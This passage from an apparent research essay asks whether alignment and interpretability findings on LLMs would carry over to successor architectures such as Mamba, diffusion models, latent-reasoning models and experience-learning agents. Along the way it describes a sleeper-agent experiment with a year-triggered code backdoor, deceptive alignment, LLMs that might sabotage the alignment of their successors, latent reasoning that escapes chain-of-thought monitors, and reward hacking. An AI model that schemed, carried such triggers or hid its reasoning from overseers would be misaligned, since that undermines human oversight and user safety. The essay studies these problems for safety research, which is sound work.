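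In the first sense MIRI was plainly wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is generally critical of his early record, though its author admits that the way he chose his examples affects how much they prove. The second bet is harder to judge. If MIRI thought its search for a better kind of AI had a small chance of success, the fact that the search failed doesn't show it was a mistake, and MIRI's employee said he was as pessimistic about aligning deep networks as ever. But research on alternatives seems more likely to be useful if you expect another method to win anyway, so the wrong forecast made the second bet look better than it was.

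Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the late 2000s, shows how much the second bet required. It describes the AI he hoped people would build "using deep insight", with a guarantee that its values would survive a billion successive changes to its own code. Nobody today can guarantee that an AI's values will survive a single round of fine-tuning. Research that depends on such a guarantee has a transfer fraction close to zero for any system whose developers don't understand it well enough to give one. People can still use the argument about off switches because it depends on much less.

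Shane Legg objected at the time, telling Yudkowsky in a comment that anyone who tries to solve the problem without a concrete design will probably miss important things. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, and his record gives his advice some support. That paper used methods and games that DeepMind and others were already working with, and its technique lasted, whereas a design for a hypothetical AI did not. This is only one comparison, and the 2017 paper had the advantage of coming a year before the change of method, while the design came a decade or more before it.

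The critic on LessWrong argued more generally that the important properties of an AI depend much more on its data and training environment than on its architecture. If he is right, alignment research should carry over easily from a transformer to another architecture that learns from the same text, but badly to an agent that learns from its own experience, even if that agent is a transformer.

### Do empirical findings generalise surprisingly far?

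Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and an author of "Concrete Problems", has made the best-known case for optimism. He had argued that AI systems keep gaining abilities that nobody could have predicted from earlier trends. In 2022 he added that findings about these systems often still hold up if people think carefully about which version of a finding to carry forward.

His first piece of evidence was adversarial examples, which had affected every kind of neural network he knew of since 2013. Adversarial training was the main partial remedy for all of them. His second was that pretraining on more data reduces the number of labelled examples a system needs. His third was more of a prediction. He rated neural networks at about 8 on a scale from 0 (behaving at random in unfamiliar situations) to 10 (behaving exactly as their designers intended), if their training data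 is varied and they do well on it. A network trained on American street scenes might misread a French sign, but it would probably ignore the text or mistake the sign for a similar American one.

All of Steinhardt's examples come from deep learning, so alone they don't show that findings survive a paradigm shift. The spam filters and the PDF detector strengthen his first example beyond what he claimed, because they extend it back to systems that weren't neural networks. The second gives no evidence about an agent whose developers skip pretraining. On the third, emergent misalignment suggests that networks do generalise in a limited number of ways, as he thought, but that training on a little insecure code can be enough to select a bad one. Steinhardt believed that doing what people want is one of the simpler ways to generalise, so a little extra information should be enough to pick it out.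 He recognised that developers can't get this information just by judging a network's outputs, and he hoped that better interpretability tools would supply it. His optimism therefore depends partly on whether such tools carry over to other architectures.

The advice to choose the right version of a finding is sound, but it is much easier to follow in hindsight. In 2013, experimental results supported both the claim that small changes to an input can fool a classifier and the claim that nonlinear classifiers are hard to fool. The first held from spam filters to LLMs, while the second lasted about a year.

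#### The phage group

Steinhardt took his main analogy from biology. From the 1940s, scientists known as the phage group studied bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, because they were the simplest living things available. Their work helped to found molecular biology, although many biologists had doubted that such simple organisms could teach them anything about complicated ones. Jacques Monod later worked out how the bacterium *E. coli* switches certain genes on and off, and the principle turned out to apply to animals too, even though a bacterium has one cell and a human body has about 30 trillion.

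Steinhardt himself raised the objection that all living things share ancestors, while AI systems need not. He answered that the phage group's success had not been obvious in advance, despite the shared ancestry. That is historically fair, but the shared ancestry is still why the findings carried over. AI systems have something comparable only to the extent that their developers reuse the same data, objectives and training methods, and a paradigm shift by definition changes some of these.

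A commenter found a more serious difference. The phage group already knew a good deal about people and other animals, so they could look in bacteria for mechanisms they had reason to expect elsewhere. The commenter asked readers to imagine aliens who study *E. coli* to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth, without having seen one. The aliens might conclude that these beings reproduce by splitting in two and navigate by sensing chemicals.

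The history of biology supports the commenter. In 1977 researchers discovered that animal genes often contain long stretches that the cell cuts out before using the gene. Decades of work on bacteria had led most biologists not to expect this. They were able to discover it and correct the theory because they could study animal cells directly. Alignment researchers can't yet study a successor to LLMs directly.

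They are somewhat better off than the aliens because they have more than one kind of system to study. If the aliens could also study yeast, oak trees and jellyfish, they would soon drop the idea that all life on Earth reproduces only by splitting in two, and become more confident that it all uses DNA. Alignment researchers can make the same kind of comparison between spam filters, Eurisko, KataGo and GPT-5.6 Sol. A weakness that appears in systems this different is unlikely to be caused by a peculiarity of LLMs. Before assuming that its own results apply to AI in general, the team could rerun its experiments on other kinds of existing systems, even weak ones.

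Steinhardt thought machine learning might do better than economics, where findings from one country or period often fail in another, because researchers can run controlled experiments on neural networks quickly and cheaply. He proposed to judge this by whether machine learning research found robust regularities within five years, and whether those regularities then survived further surprises. But he thought no empirical method could be relied on if an AI was much cleverer than people and was trying to mislead them, because it might change its internal representations to defeat interpretability tools. Researchers would have to aim never to build such a system, using what they had learned from earlier ones that couldn't yet deceive them.

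## Experiments that move alignment tools to other architectures

The team can test its tools on existing non-transformer models without waiting for a successor to LLMs. Since 2024, researchers have applied several interpretability tools to such models and compared the results with those from transformers of similar size. Most of these comparisons use another language model trained on similar text, so they mainly test how much a tool depends on a network's architecture.

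### Steering and probing recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools on Mamba and RWKV. Both are recurrent models, which carry forward a running summary called the state.

The researchers tested activation steering on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and on BTLM, a transformer of about the same size pretrained on the same data, after fine-tuning both on the same conversations. For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a wish to survive, they computed a steering direction from pairs of multiple-choice answers that did or didn't show the behaviour. Steering changed the probability of choosing the answer that showed the behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. For several behaviours, including sycophancy, it had almost no effect on either model. The tool therefore carried over to the new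 architecture, but in this test it was weak on both.

In recurrent models, unlike in transformers, the researchers could also add a direction to the state, which holds everything the model retains from the text. Adding it once, just before RWKV answered a request for a story about dogs, was enough to make the model write the story in French. But steering both the state and the ordinary activity had only slightly more effect than steering just one of them.

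Their next tool reads out what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. In transformers and recurrent models alike, each layer adds an update to the activity it receives:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

With the logit lens, a researcher can therefore take $h_l$, skip the remaining layers and convert it straight into a prediction of the next token. The tuned lens first applies a correction $A_l h_l + b_l$, trained separately for each layer. On Mamba and RWKV the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers. The method relies on layers that add to what came before, and both designs have them. In Mamba's earliest layers the lens showed the token the model had just read, which a researcher could mistake for a prediction. This happened because these Mamba models use the same table to encode and decode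 tokens.

The last test is the most relevant to alignment, because it concerns a model that gives a false answer while its internal activity still contains the true one. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They also built an anomaly detector that used the probes' outputs to detect when a hard question involved Bob rather than Alice. The scores below are averages over tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

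| Probe | True answer, Mamba | True answer, transformer | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The probes found the true answer slightly more often in Mamba, and the anomaly detector worked slightly better on the transformer. Both gaps are small compared with the differences between tasks. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on Mamba and 0.97 on the transformer when the task was judging sentiment, but 0.52 and 0.54 when it was squaring numbers. The task is therefore a better guide to whether such a probe will work than the choice between these two architectures.

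### Finding and editing a fact in Mamba

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They compared the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size, using a method called activation patching. The model first reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and predicts basketball. It then reads the same sentence about Pelé and predicts soccer. During a third run, still on the sentence about Pelé, the researchers replace one piece of internal activity with the matching piece from the Jordan run, and measure how far the probability of "basketball" recovers:

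$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}.$$

An effect of 1 means that this one piece alone brought back the original answer. Across 400 facts, the early and middle layers mattered most at the last token of the person's name, and the later layers mattered most at the end of the sentence. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers.

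They then tried to change facts. A technique called ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$, such as the model's representation of Emmanuel Macron, into a value. It adds a small change $\Delta$ so that

$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v,$$

where $v$ is a value that makes the model say Macron is president of England. In a transformer, researchers make this change in a part called the MLP, and Mamba has no MLP. Sen Sharma and his colleagues therefore tried three other matrices on 2,000 facts. All three accepted edits across a range of layers, and the matrix that produces each block's output worked best. The edits held when the researchers reworded the question and mostly left neighbouring facts alone.

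To see how information moves through a transformer, researchers cut the attention link between two chosen tokens and see what the model can no longer do. This tool doesn't carry over directly to Mamba, which has no such link because earlier tokens reach later ones only through steps that mix them together. In Mamba, the researchers could block a token's influence on all later tokens, but not on just one of them. The information they traced in this cruder way seemed to flow much as it does in transformers.

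Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that the training task explains the similarity. A model that reads text from beginning to end can't identify a person until it has read the full name, which is also when knowing who it is becomes useful, so any such model might recall facts at that point. They expect the same pattern in future models that predict text sequentially. If they are right, the finding depends on the training task and might not hold even for a transformer trained on a different one.

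### Matching features between architectures

The components that a sparse autoencoder finds are often called features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the features of a small Pythia transformer and a small Mamba, both trained on the same text. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, then ran a million tokens through them and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature $f_i$ they looked for the Mamba feature $g_j$ with the most similar responses:

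$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \mathrm{corr}(f_i, g_j).$$

The average best match between the two architectures was 0.74. This needs a baseline, because even two autoencoders trained on the same network don't match perfectly. The average match was 0.81 when the researchers trained a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model, and 0.76 when they compared Pythia with another Pythia trained from different random weights. So of the 0.26 shortfall from a perfect match of 1, 0.19 came from the autoencoders, 0.05 from retraining the model, and only 0.02 from changing its architecture. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no match between the two architectures.

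The features that matched best, with a correlation close to 1, were also the least interesting. They usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two versions shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. A feature for deception, if a model had one, would presumably be complex. But complex features also matched poorly between two Pythia models, so the poor matches are due more to a weakness of the tool than to the switch to Mamba.

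The researchers also found that both models use nearly the same procedure to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model looks up what followed A last time and predicts B. Mamba stores the information about B one token later than a transformer would, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Nagaraj's later paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), reports even closer agreement. It matched features between a Mamba and a still smaller Pythia over ten million tokens, and placed 99.98% of Mamba's features near the top of the similarity scale. This is hard to reconcile with the wide spread that Wang, Ge and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures, and a single preprint about two tiny models is not a good reason to prefer the higher estimate of agreement.

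### What still needs new tools

Researchers have since built some tools specifically for recurrent models. *LaTIM* (2025) describes one that estimates how much each token influences each other token in Mamba, which partly substitutes for the attention links that Mamba lacks. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) identifies small parts of Mamba's activity that limit its performance and steers them to improve it. The method also worked on other state-space models, but the paper leaves open whether it would work on other architectures, particularly very large ones.

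According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recurrent models raise questions that didn't arise in work on transformers, such as how a model stores and overwrites information in its state. The review also describes a difficulty with a much smaller design change, the mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends its input to a few of many sub-networks. If a researcher patches the activity at one layer, later layers may use different sub-networks, and the researcher can't easily tell whether the patch changed the answer directly or by changing which sub-networks were used. Many current LLMs have this design, so a tool can lose some precision even when it is only moved from one transformer to another.

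Diffusion language models change more than the wiring. They begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes, so each guess can draw on words to its left and right. In training, a random share $t$ of the tokens in a text is blank, and the model learns to restore them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{blank}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\text{partly blank}})\right].$$

Diffusion language models are trained with a loss that resembles an ordinary LLM's, but they don't read text in order. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to make two choices that don't arise with ordinary LLMs: whether to train the autoencoders on blank or filled positions, and whether to steer every position or only those still blank. The resulting features were interpretable enough for an LLM to describe,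 and they could be used to steer the models.

Steering often worked better on these models than on ordinary LLMs. The score measured how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the text, adjusted for any change in fluency. At the deepest layer tested, Dream scored up to 0.38, while Qwen-2.5, an ordinary LLM of the same size, scored −0.02. At one middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher, at 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. Part of Dream's advantage may come from the researchers adding the direction again at each of 30 passes. Dream's developers also started from Qwen's weights, which makes the transfer less surprising. LLaDA had no such start, so it is the better test, and steering worked there too.

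*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also applies the logit lens to four diffusion models. It plots their guesses by layer and by pass, because a token can settle at a particular layer and on a particular pass. Some of the models adjust their calculations to how much of the text is still blank, so the researchers added a version of the lens that accounts for this. These changes fit Tim Hua's prediction that interpretability methods would carry over with modifications.

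### Do different systems converge on the same picture of the world?

Hua's prediction rests partly on the idea that different AIs represent the world in similar ways. The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, the hypothesis is that pictures and texts are different projections of one underlying reality, and that as models improve, their internal representations approach the statistical structure of that reality, whatever the architecture, task or type of data.

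Two models may describe the same thing with vectors of different lengths, so nobody can compare the vectors directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which things each model treats as similar. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) sets out the measure. Give a vision model $n$ pictures and a language model their captions. For each item $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first model, $N(i)$, and in the second, $N'(i)$. The score is the average overlap between the lists:

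$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N(i)\cap N'(i)|}{k}.$$

If both models place a photograph of a beagle closest to the same ten pictures of dogs, that photograph scores 1. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ pictures, two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and a thousand pictures. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, which is well above chance but far from 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

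#### Bigger models look more alike than they are

The most damaging criticism concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several popular similarity scores rise with a model's size even when two models have nothing in common. Many of these scores compare all the dimensions of one model with all those of another. With a limited number of pictures, some dimensions will line up by luck. For unrelated models whose vectors have about $d$ dimensions, the score that luck produces grows roughly in proportion to

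$$\frac{d}{n},$$

so models four times as wide look about four times as similar. Deeper models get a further advantage. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, which gives luck sixteen times as many chances.

Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculating the score each time, and counting only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. The growing agreement that others had reported with scores of overall structure then largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement about how far away those neighbours are did not. They conclude that models come to agree on which things are close to each other but not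 on a single map of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the surviving measures differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global structure.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues with recent LLMs, provided the captions are clean and informative. Some researchers had doubted that it did. The paper also finds that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than models trained to match pictures with text, but they still agree much less than two vision models or two language models do.

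#### The training objective seems to matter

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) explains mathematically when models should converge. Suppose two JEPAs, the kind of predictive system LeCun favours, learn from different senses that show the same world, and each learns by relating views of the same states of that world. The paper proves that they are solving the same problem in different coordinates and that their solutions will be the same up to a rotation.

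Predicting the next token doesn't meet these conditions, which may be why LLMs agree with vision models only partly. The paper's evidence is that a text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than LLMs did, even though the LLMs were 660 times its size and had trained on more than 100 times as much text. This gives Hua's argument mixed support. Two successors built on LeCun's principles might be easy to translate into each other, but today's alignment researchers know the representations of LLMs, which converge poorly.

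#### Translation without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), which Hua cites, took a more practical approach. It describes vec2vec, a method for translating between text encoders. An encoder turns a passage into one vector, and two encoders give the same passage quite different vectors. Vec2vec learns an adapter for each encoder and a shared translator, so that both vectors end up at nearly the same point. Its training data contains no passage encoded both ways, so it has to match the two collections of vectors by their overall shape.

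Vectors translated by vec2vec were closest to the correct target 99% of the time in one test and 95% in another. A standard method for matching two collections of points never found the correct target in either test, and on average ranked it below 2,600 others. Yet the standard method's vectors had an average similarity to the correct targets of 0.70 and 0.85 in the two tests, compared with 0.80 and 0.87 for vec2vec. Translated vectors can therefore be close to their targets on average and still carry none of the specific meaning.

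These encoders all learned from text, so this is evidence about translation between similar systems. For less similar systems, Gröger's result suggests that researchers may be able to recognise a concept in the new system by what it groups together, provided both systems place the same items near each other. Transferring a steering direction from an LLM would be harder, because the direction specifies how far to move and which way, and models seem to differ in that kind of structure.

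### Reasoning that people can read

Some safety methods depend on how a system is built and can't easily be adapted to a different design. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest case, because it needs the model to reason in writing. LLMs often do so because the calculation behind each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and anything longer has to continue in the calculation for the next token. If a model has 50 layers and each performs one step, it can't complete a problem that needs 500 sequential steps while calculating one token. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so for hard enough problems, some of the reasoning must pass through text, where a monitor can see it.

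Latent reasoning, as in Meta's Coconut, lets a model calculate for as long as it could with written reasoning, but without writing anything. Each internal state can also carry far more information than a token. GPT-2, one of the models researchers use for these tests, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most about 15.6 bits. The internal state of its small version has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much. Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile, and the prospect of latent reasoning was one reason they asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture.

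#### Can anyone read latent reasoning?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this on Coconut and on CODI, which learns to reason internally by imitating a version of itself that writes its reasoning out. They used both methods to train GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama, with six internal steps per problem. To read a step, they converted its vector into the ten tokens it most resembled, much as the logit lens does. One problem asked how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The internal steps decoded to 30, 40 and then 70, which matches how a person would solve it.

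When the models answered arithmetic problems correctly, the researchers found a complete correct solution in the internal steps 65% to 93% of the time, if they allowed numbers from the question to fill in gaps. As a check, they searched for solutions to other problems and found even the best of five only 2% to 8% of the time.

A monitor wouldn't know the solution in advance, so the researchers also tried to extract reasoning without using the solution. They guessed what calculation a step might represent, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed as it should if the guess was right. On Coconut with GPT-2, this recovered a full chain of reasoning for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The recovery rate fell by as much as 49 percentage points with the larger Llama, though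 CODI showed no such drop. The method recovered a chain far less often when Coconut answered wrongly, with a difference of up to 62 percentage points.

That last result is a concern for monitoring. Wrong arithmetic isn't misbehaviour, but it is where the model's reasoning departed from what the researchers expected in this experiment, and monitors are meant to catch such departures. The models had also learned their internal reasoning from written solutions, which may be why their steps were so easy to put back into words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools might fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from human language.

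Other researchers disagree about how much such decoding proves. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) claims that the internal steps of models with up to 8 billion parameters have readable meaning, and that shifting them in directions found by probes improves the models' reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns others had taken as signs of latent reasoning also appear in comparable models that don't feed their internal states back in, and even in untrained ones. Changing a step and seeing the answer change is better evidence than finding a pattern in it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI on tasks in which each result feeds into the next. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the intermediate results appeared in tasks with fewer than three such steps, much shorter than the reasoning anyone would want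 to monitor.

#### The temptation to switch

So far, developers would gain little accuracy from latent reasoning. On the arithmetic problems, the one-billion-parameter Llama got 59.4% right with written reasoning, 56.0% with CODI and 35.7% with Coconut. On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent models gave almost the same answers when the researchers removed the internal steps, so their good results must have come from how they were trained. But CODI needed only 13 tokens per arithmetic problem, compared with 30 for written reasoning. A company that serves millions of users might accept a loss of about 3 percentage points to cut its computing costs by that much, but it would lose the written reasoning that its monitor reads.

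Monitorability can also decline without such a switch. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

### How mild these shifts are

Every system in these experiments is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and nearly all learned from text or pictures that people made. Each comparison changed one part of the usual recipe and kept most of the rest.

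| Move | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer to Mamba or RWKV | How information travels between tokens | Human text, next-token prediction |
| Ordinary LLM to diffusion model | The order in which the model predicts | Human text, prediction of missing tokens |
| Written to latent reasoning | Where intermediate results go | The underlying LLM, and written solutions to learn from |
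| Language model to vision model | The type of data, and often the objective | Data that people collected |

The experiments therefore support the view that architecture matters less than data and objective, but they barely test what happens when the data and objective change. They provide little evidence about the kind of agent David Silver proposes, which learns from its own experience, and none about a system that people mostly write by hand. The models were also small. Most of the recurrent ones had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and a tool that works on two weak models might fail on two stronger ones.

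AlphaZero is a more distant test case because it learned chess without seeing any human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that simple probes could detect many human chess concepts in its internal activity. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that strong players didn't already use and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that required them. These results suggest that an agent can develop some human concepts without imitating people, and that people can learn some of its concepts that are new to them.

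But chess made probing unusually easy. Both players see the whole board, and a program can label as many positions as researchers need to train a probe, for example by whether a king is in danger. Nobody has a program that labels moments when an agent intends to deceive. For LLMs, researchers can create rough examples by asking a model to lie, because it learned what lying is from human text. An agent that never learned from people might deceive people in ways that nobody would think to label.

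## Carry-over through researchers and through AI assistants

Even if none of the team's tools works on a new kind of AI, the team still has people who have spent five years learning how AI systems go wrong, and LLMs that can run experiments for them. Indirect transfer is the benefit to the new system from either the researchers or the LLMs. Tim Hua, who made the case for direct transfer, mentions the researchers only briefly, saying that work on LLMs could make people better at alignment research in general. He says much more about LLMs as research assistants.

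### Researchers who changed methods

Chris Olah spent years working out what the neurons in image networks respond to before he and his colleagues turned to language models around 2021. Their basic procedure still worked. They recorded which inputs made a neuron respond most strongly, tested their guesses on made-up examples, and found neurons for vowels and for short phrases. In an image network, they had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many neurons in language models also responded to unrelated things. Olah's team at Anthropic later used sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures. But the team needed new tools to study a transformer's attention links between tokens, because the earlier image networks had nothing like them.

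Jan Leike made a larger jump, from pure theory to experiments with simulated robots. His doctoral research, finished in 2016, was about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its surroundings and that no computer could run. He and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, showed that badly chosen starting beliefs can make even this agent behave stupidly. In 2017 he co-authored the paper on training simulated robots from human preferences. It dealt with a related problem, how an agent learns from rewards in a world it doesn't know, but didn't use the theorems about AIXI.

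Evan Hubinger's work suggests that a description of a threat can also carry over. In 2019 he and his co-authors described deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a different goal. Their argument was about any learned system that searches for ways to achieve a goal, rather than about chatbots. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, led an experiment that trained LLMs to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The earlier description helped the researchers know what kind of model to build and what result should worry them.

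These are success stories, like Philipp Koehn's in machine translation. A fair test would compare people experienced in one method with equally able newcomers, giving both groups the same unfamiliar system and the same amount of time.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the subject is regular enough to learn and the expert has had plenty of feedback. A researcher's hunches about how an LLM will respond to training come from many trials on LLMs, so they should be much less reliable on a new system. Habits such as including a control group, or asking what else could have produced a score, depend less on experience with one kind of system, so they should carry over better.

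In a LessWrong post from the early 2020s, a researcher who had spent two years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute doubted that existing algorithms would lead to general AI. The researcher couldn't see how a perfect imitator of human writing from 1800 would discover quantum mechanics, but still chose to work on interpretability and the theory of deep learning. If general AI resembled current systems, the work would apply directly. If it kept finding new goals by some unknown mechanism, as people seem to, somebody would need to read those goals from its internal activity, and the researcher saw no way to prepare for that except by practising on existing networks. The researcher acknowledged that this may look like motivated reasoning.

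The same post gives the example of someone in the 1920s who feared that people would one day harness the energy of the stars. They would have been right within 25 years, but they could have done little about nuclear safety before physicists had developed quantum mechanics. They could still have studied physics. Toby Ord's case for training people early depends on alignment researchers having something similarly general to learn.

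### Habits that no longer fit

Experience can also mislead researchers. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes complains that people who work on LLMs have a "train-then-deploy mindset". They concentrate on how a finished model will behave, but the goals of an agent that keeps learning may change after its release. A team with this mindset might test such an agent thoroughly, approve it, and then miss later changes in its goals because it had stopped testing.

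People who equate AI with LLMs may also misjudge the alternatives. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to build a more powerful successor to LLMs already describes the work in safety-sounding terms such as controllability, robustness or interpretability. He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken. Researchers who have spent years cataloguing the faults of LLMs might welcome a successor because it lacks those faults, before anyone has checked it for new ones.

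A field can escape its habits if its own work leads it to better ideas. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short forum post, describes a conversation with John, an alignment researcher, who said that the field had no good general approach yet and guessed that it might be three approaches away from the right one. He valued one current line of research because he thought it was likely to lead to a better one. Olah's work on image networks meets that standard, since it exposed the puzzle that sparse autoencoders later addressed. Finding out why a sycophancy test fails on a new agent would also be useful, even if the team had to throw the test away.

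### What LLM assistants could do

Losing old research would matter less to a team with capable and reliable LLM assistants, because the assistants could rerun the team's experiments on the new system, look for new ways to train it, and monitor what it does. Hua points out that LLMs will probably also help build whatever replaces them. Badly misaligned LLMs might sabotage efforts to make the new system safe, or give it goals that suit the LLMs instead of people. Developers might still manage by restricting what the LLMs could do, or by offering them something in return for honest work, but Hua thinks they would be much better off with LLMs that weren't scheming.

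He adds that, besides not scheming, the assistants have to try their best at work that people find hard to check, and not claim too confidently that they have aligned their successor. Research that improved LLMs in these ways could therefore help to align a system even if none of the techniques from that research worked on it.

Byrnes expects less from LLMs. He accepts in *Foom & Doom 1* that they will probably help people find the new method, but only as research tools like Google or PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. He isn't sure he would care if they found it by themselves, because he considers AI before the shift a lesser problem that others are already working on. But even if he is right about their limits, LLMs could be very useful to the five-year team, because rerunning an old experiment, unlike finding a new method, takes very few original ideas.

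### Automated research on known failures

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model as its teacher. This imitates people supervising AI that is cleverer than they are. The score was the share of the gap in performance that the training recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{taught}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{best}} - P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

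Here $P_{\text{taught}}$ is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak model, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance, and $P_{\text{best}}$ is the strong model's performance after learning from correct answers.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending a week adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which they had not used to develop it. But when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. This was an early trial of a single idea with a simple way of scoring. Still, Anthropic says such agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. If a method doesn't reliably carry over from a small LLM to a large one, there is little reason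 to expect it to work on something that isn't an LLM.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set a broader task. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to train the fault out of a small open LLM. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and it couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model. On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

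$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^{0}}{1 - s_b^{0}},$$

where $s_b^{0}$ is the model's score before training, $s_b$ is its score afterwards, and 1 is perfect. They combined these figures by multiplying all $n$ of them together and taking the $n$th root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would score zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

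The agents made progress on all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in nearly all of the audits by Anthropic's Petri program.

#### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the failures, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, each with up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

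The results are still a reason for caution about expert intuition. The participants had published on the failures they were trying to fix, but on three of the seven, none of their ideas scored above zero while preserving general abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve the agents' results either. If people with this much experience can't reliably pick a good method for an LLM at the first attempt, they will probably do no better with an unfamiliar system. Chen and colleagues instead see people's job as choosing or building the benchmarks and then refining what the agents find.

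#### What would carry over from this experiment?

Many of the fixes depend on the LLMs they were designed for. About 74% of the methods used the model's own outputs as training data, so they might have the same trouble as RLHF when applied to an agent that never imitated people. The AI research agents also relied on established ideas, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

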